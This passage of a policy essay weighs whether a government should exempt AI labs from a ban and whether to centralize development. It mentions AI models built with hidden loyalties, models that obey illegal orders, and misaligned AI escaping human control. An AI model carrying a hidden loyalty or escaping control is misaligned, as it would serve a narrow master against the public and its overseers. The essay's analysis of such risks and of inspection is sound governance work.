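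Even this plan would leave more in private hands than nuclear law allows. Aschenbrenner notes that companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. He calls his plan "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

Aschenbrenner also expects the companies to sell civilian versions later, as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. He sees this as a benefit. Under a ban, this return to civil use would turn the exemption into a loophole, though in this case Congress would have known about it from the start.

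His case for government control rests on a comparison of institutions. No chief executive should command something that powerful, he argues, and the constitution, courts and elections have restrained the American state for a very long time. Special governance at AI labs, by contrast, collapsed the first time anyone tested it. (He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.)

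This is a serious argument, and it is hard to see why a lab's board should be a better check than Congress. But Aschenbrenner's list of restraints includes generals who refuse illegal orders, and *AI-Enabled Coups* is largely about what happens when AI replaces people who might refuse. OpenAI says the Pentagon asked it for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Such a model would weaken a restraint Aschenbrenner relies on, unless somebody trained it to refuse clearly illegal orders and tested that it did.

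The forum scorecard graded the forecast "open" in mid-2026 because national-security involvement was growing but there was no government project. In October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the force had no statutory authority or budget. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a one-page safety accord with no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. One of the four leaders, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

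Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that the labs would become defense contractors, with cleared staff and models on classified networks. So far he has been wrong that this would happen through a merger. The labs remain rivals, earn most of their revenue from civilian customers and are in legal disputes with the government. His timeline allows two more years for a merger to happen.

*Soft nationalization* more modestly predicted that Washington would not slow frontier AI without an international agreement that included rivals such as China. That has mostly been correct. The order to switch off two of Anthropic's models was a slight exception, although it restricted access to those models and not research on new ones.

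### One project or several

If a government exempted only one builder, the arrangement would come close to the single project that Hadshar and Davidson analyse. They compare one Western project with several on three points:

- A single project would reduce racing between Western labs. It might also prompt China to speed up, so the effect on the larger race is unclear.
- It would have more resources for security and fewer systems to protect. It would also be a more tempting target.
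- It would concentrate power, because no rival would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and because a president can work much more closely with one project than with five.

Their best guess is that centralizing would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress how uncertain this is, and say no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

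The answer depends heavily on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept a dangerous concentration of power in exchange for an end to racing, or prefer a ban with no exemption, as Yudkowsky does.

Defense contracting lets a government be heavily involved in AI without combining development into one project. The Pentagon does this now by buying from labs that would exist without it. Under a ban, contracting would sustain several projects only if Congress funded several.

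Some of Hadshar and Davidson's remedies would also stop working. To limit the leading lab's advantage, they suggest making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rival labs the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. Exempt labs could still trade weights with one another, but the public could not buy access to the models. Hadshar and Davidson consider public access to advanced AI an important counterweight to the labs and the government.

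They also suggest an arrangement that would still work under a ban, in which a central project may only train and safety-test the basic model and must then share it with several companies that adapt it. A government could own that project and exempt contractors only for adapting the model, so that none of them would train a general model. But the central project would still control the basic model, and anyone who hid a loyalty in it would reach every contractor.

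### Rival suppliers, refusals and elections

Defenders of an exemption have three replies to the argument about power. One is that competing suppliers can check the state. So far, competition seems to have mostly checked the suppliers, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon replaced Claude. Because the government can turn to rivals, any one lab is less able to dictate terms to the government, and its refusal is less effective.

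Rival labs could be more useful as inspectors. A competing lab has the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in another lab's model and a strong motive to look for one. But it also has a motive to exaggerate what it finds and to learn the other lab's methods, so an independent inspector would have to supervise the work and check the findings.

The second reply is that a supplier can refuse to build something dangerous. Anthropic refused and survived, but it still had civil customers. Researchers might be the better protection under a ban, since a lab cannot easily train a frontier model if they resign. That protection would weaken as AI took over more of the research.

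The third reply is that elected governments answer to voters and courts, and lab executives do not. This is a strong argument against leaving general AI in private hands, but a weaker reason to trust a secret programme, because voters cannot punish what they do not know about, and a lab can train several new models between elections.

Courts can act faster, and in August a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But that case reached a judge because Hegseth had announced the punishment publicly and the company wanted to sue. If an agency ordered an illegally loyal model and the lab was willing to build it, neither would go to court, and hardly anyone else would know about it. An exemption could address this by giving an independent inspector the right to sue.
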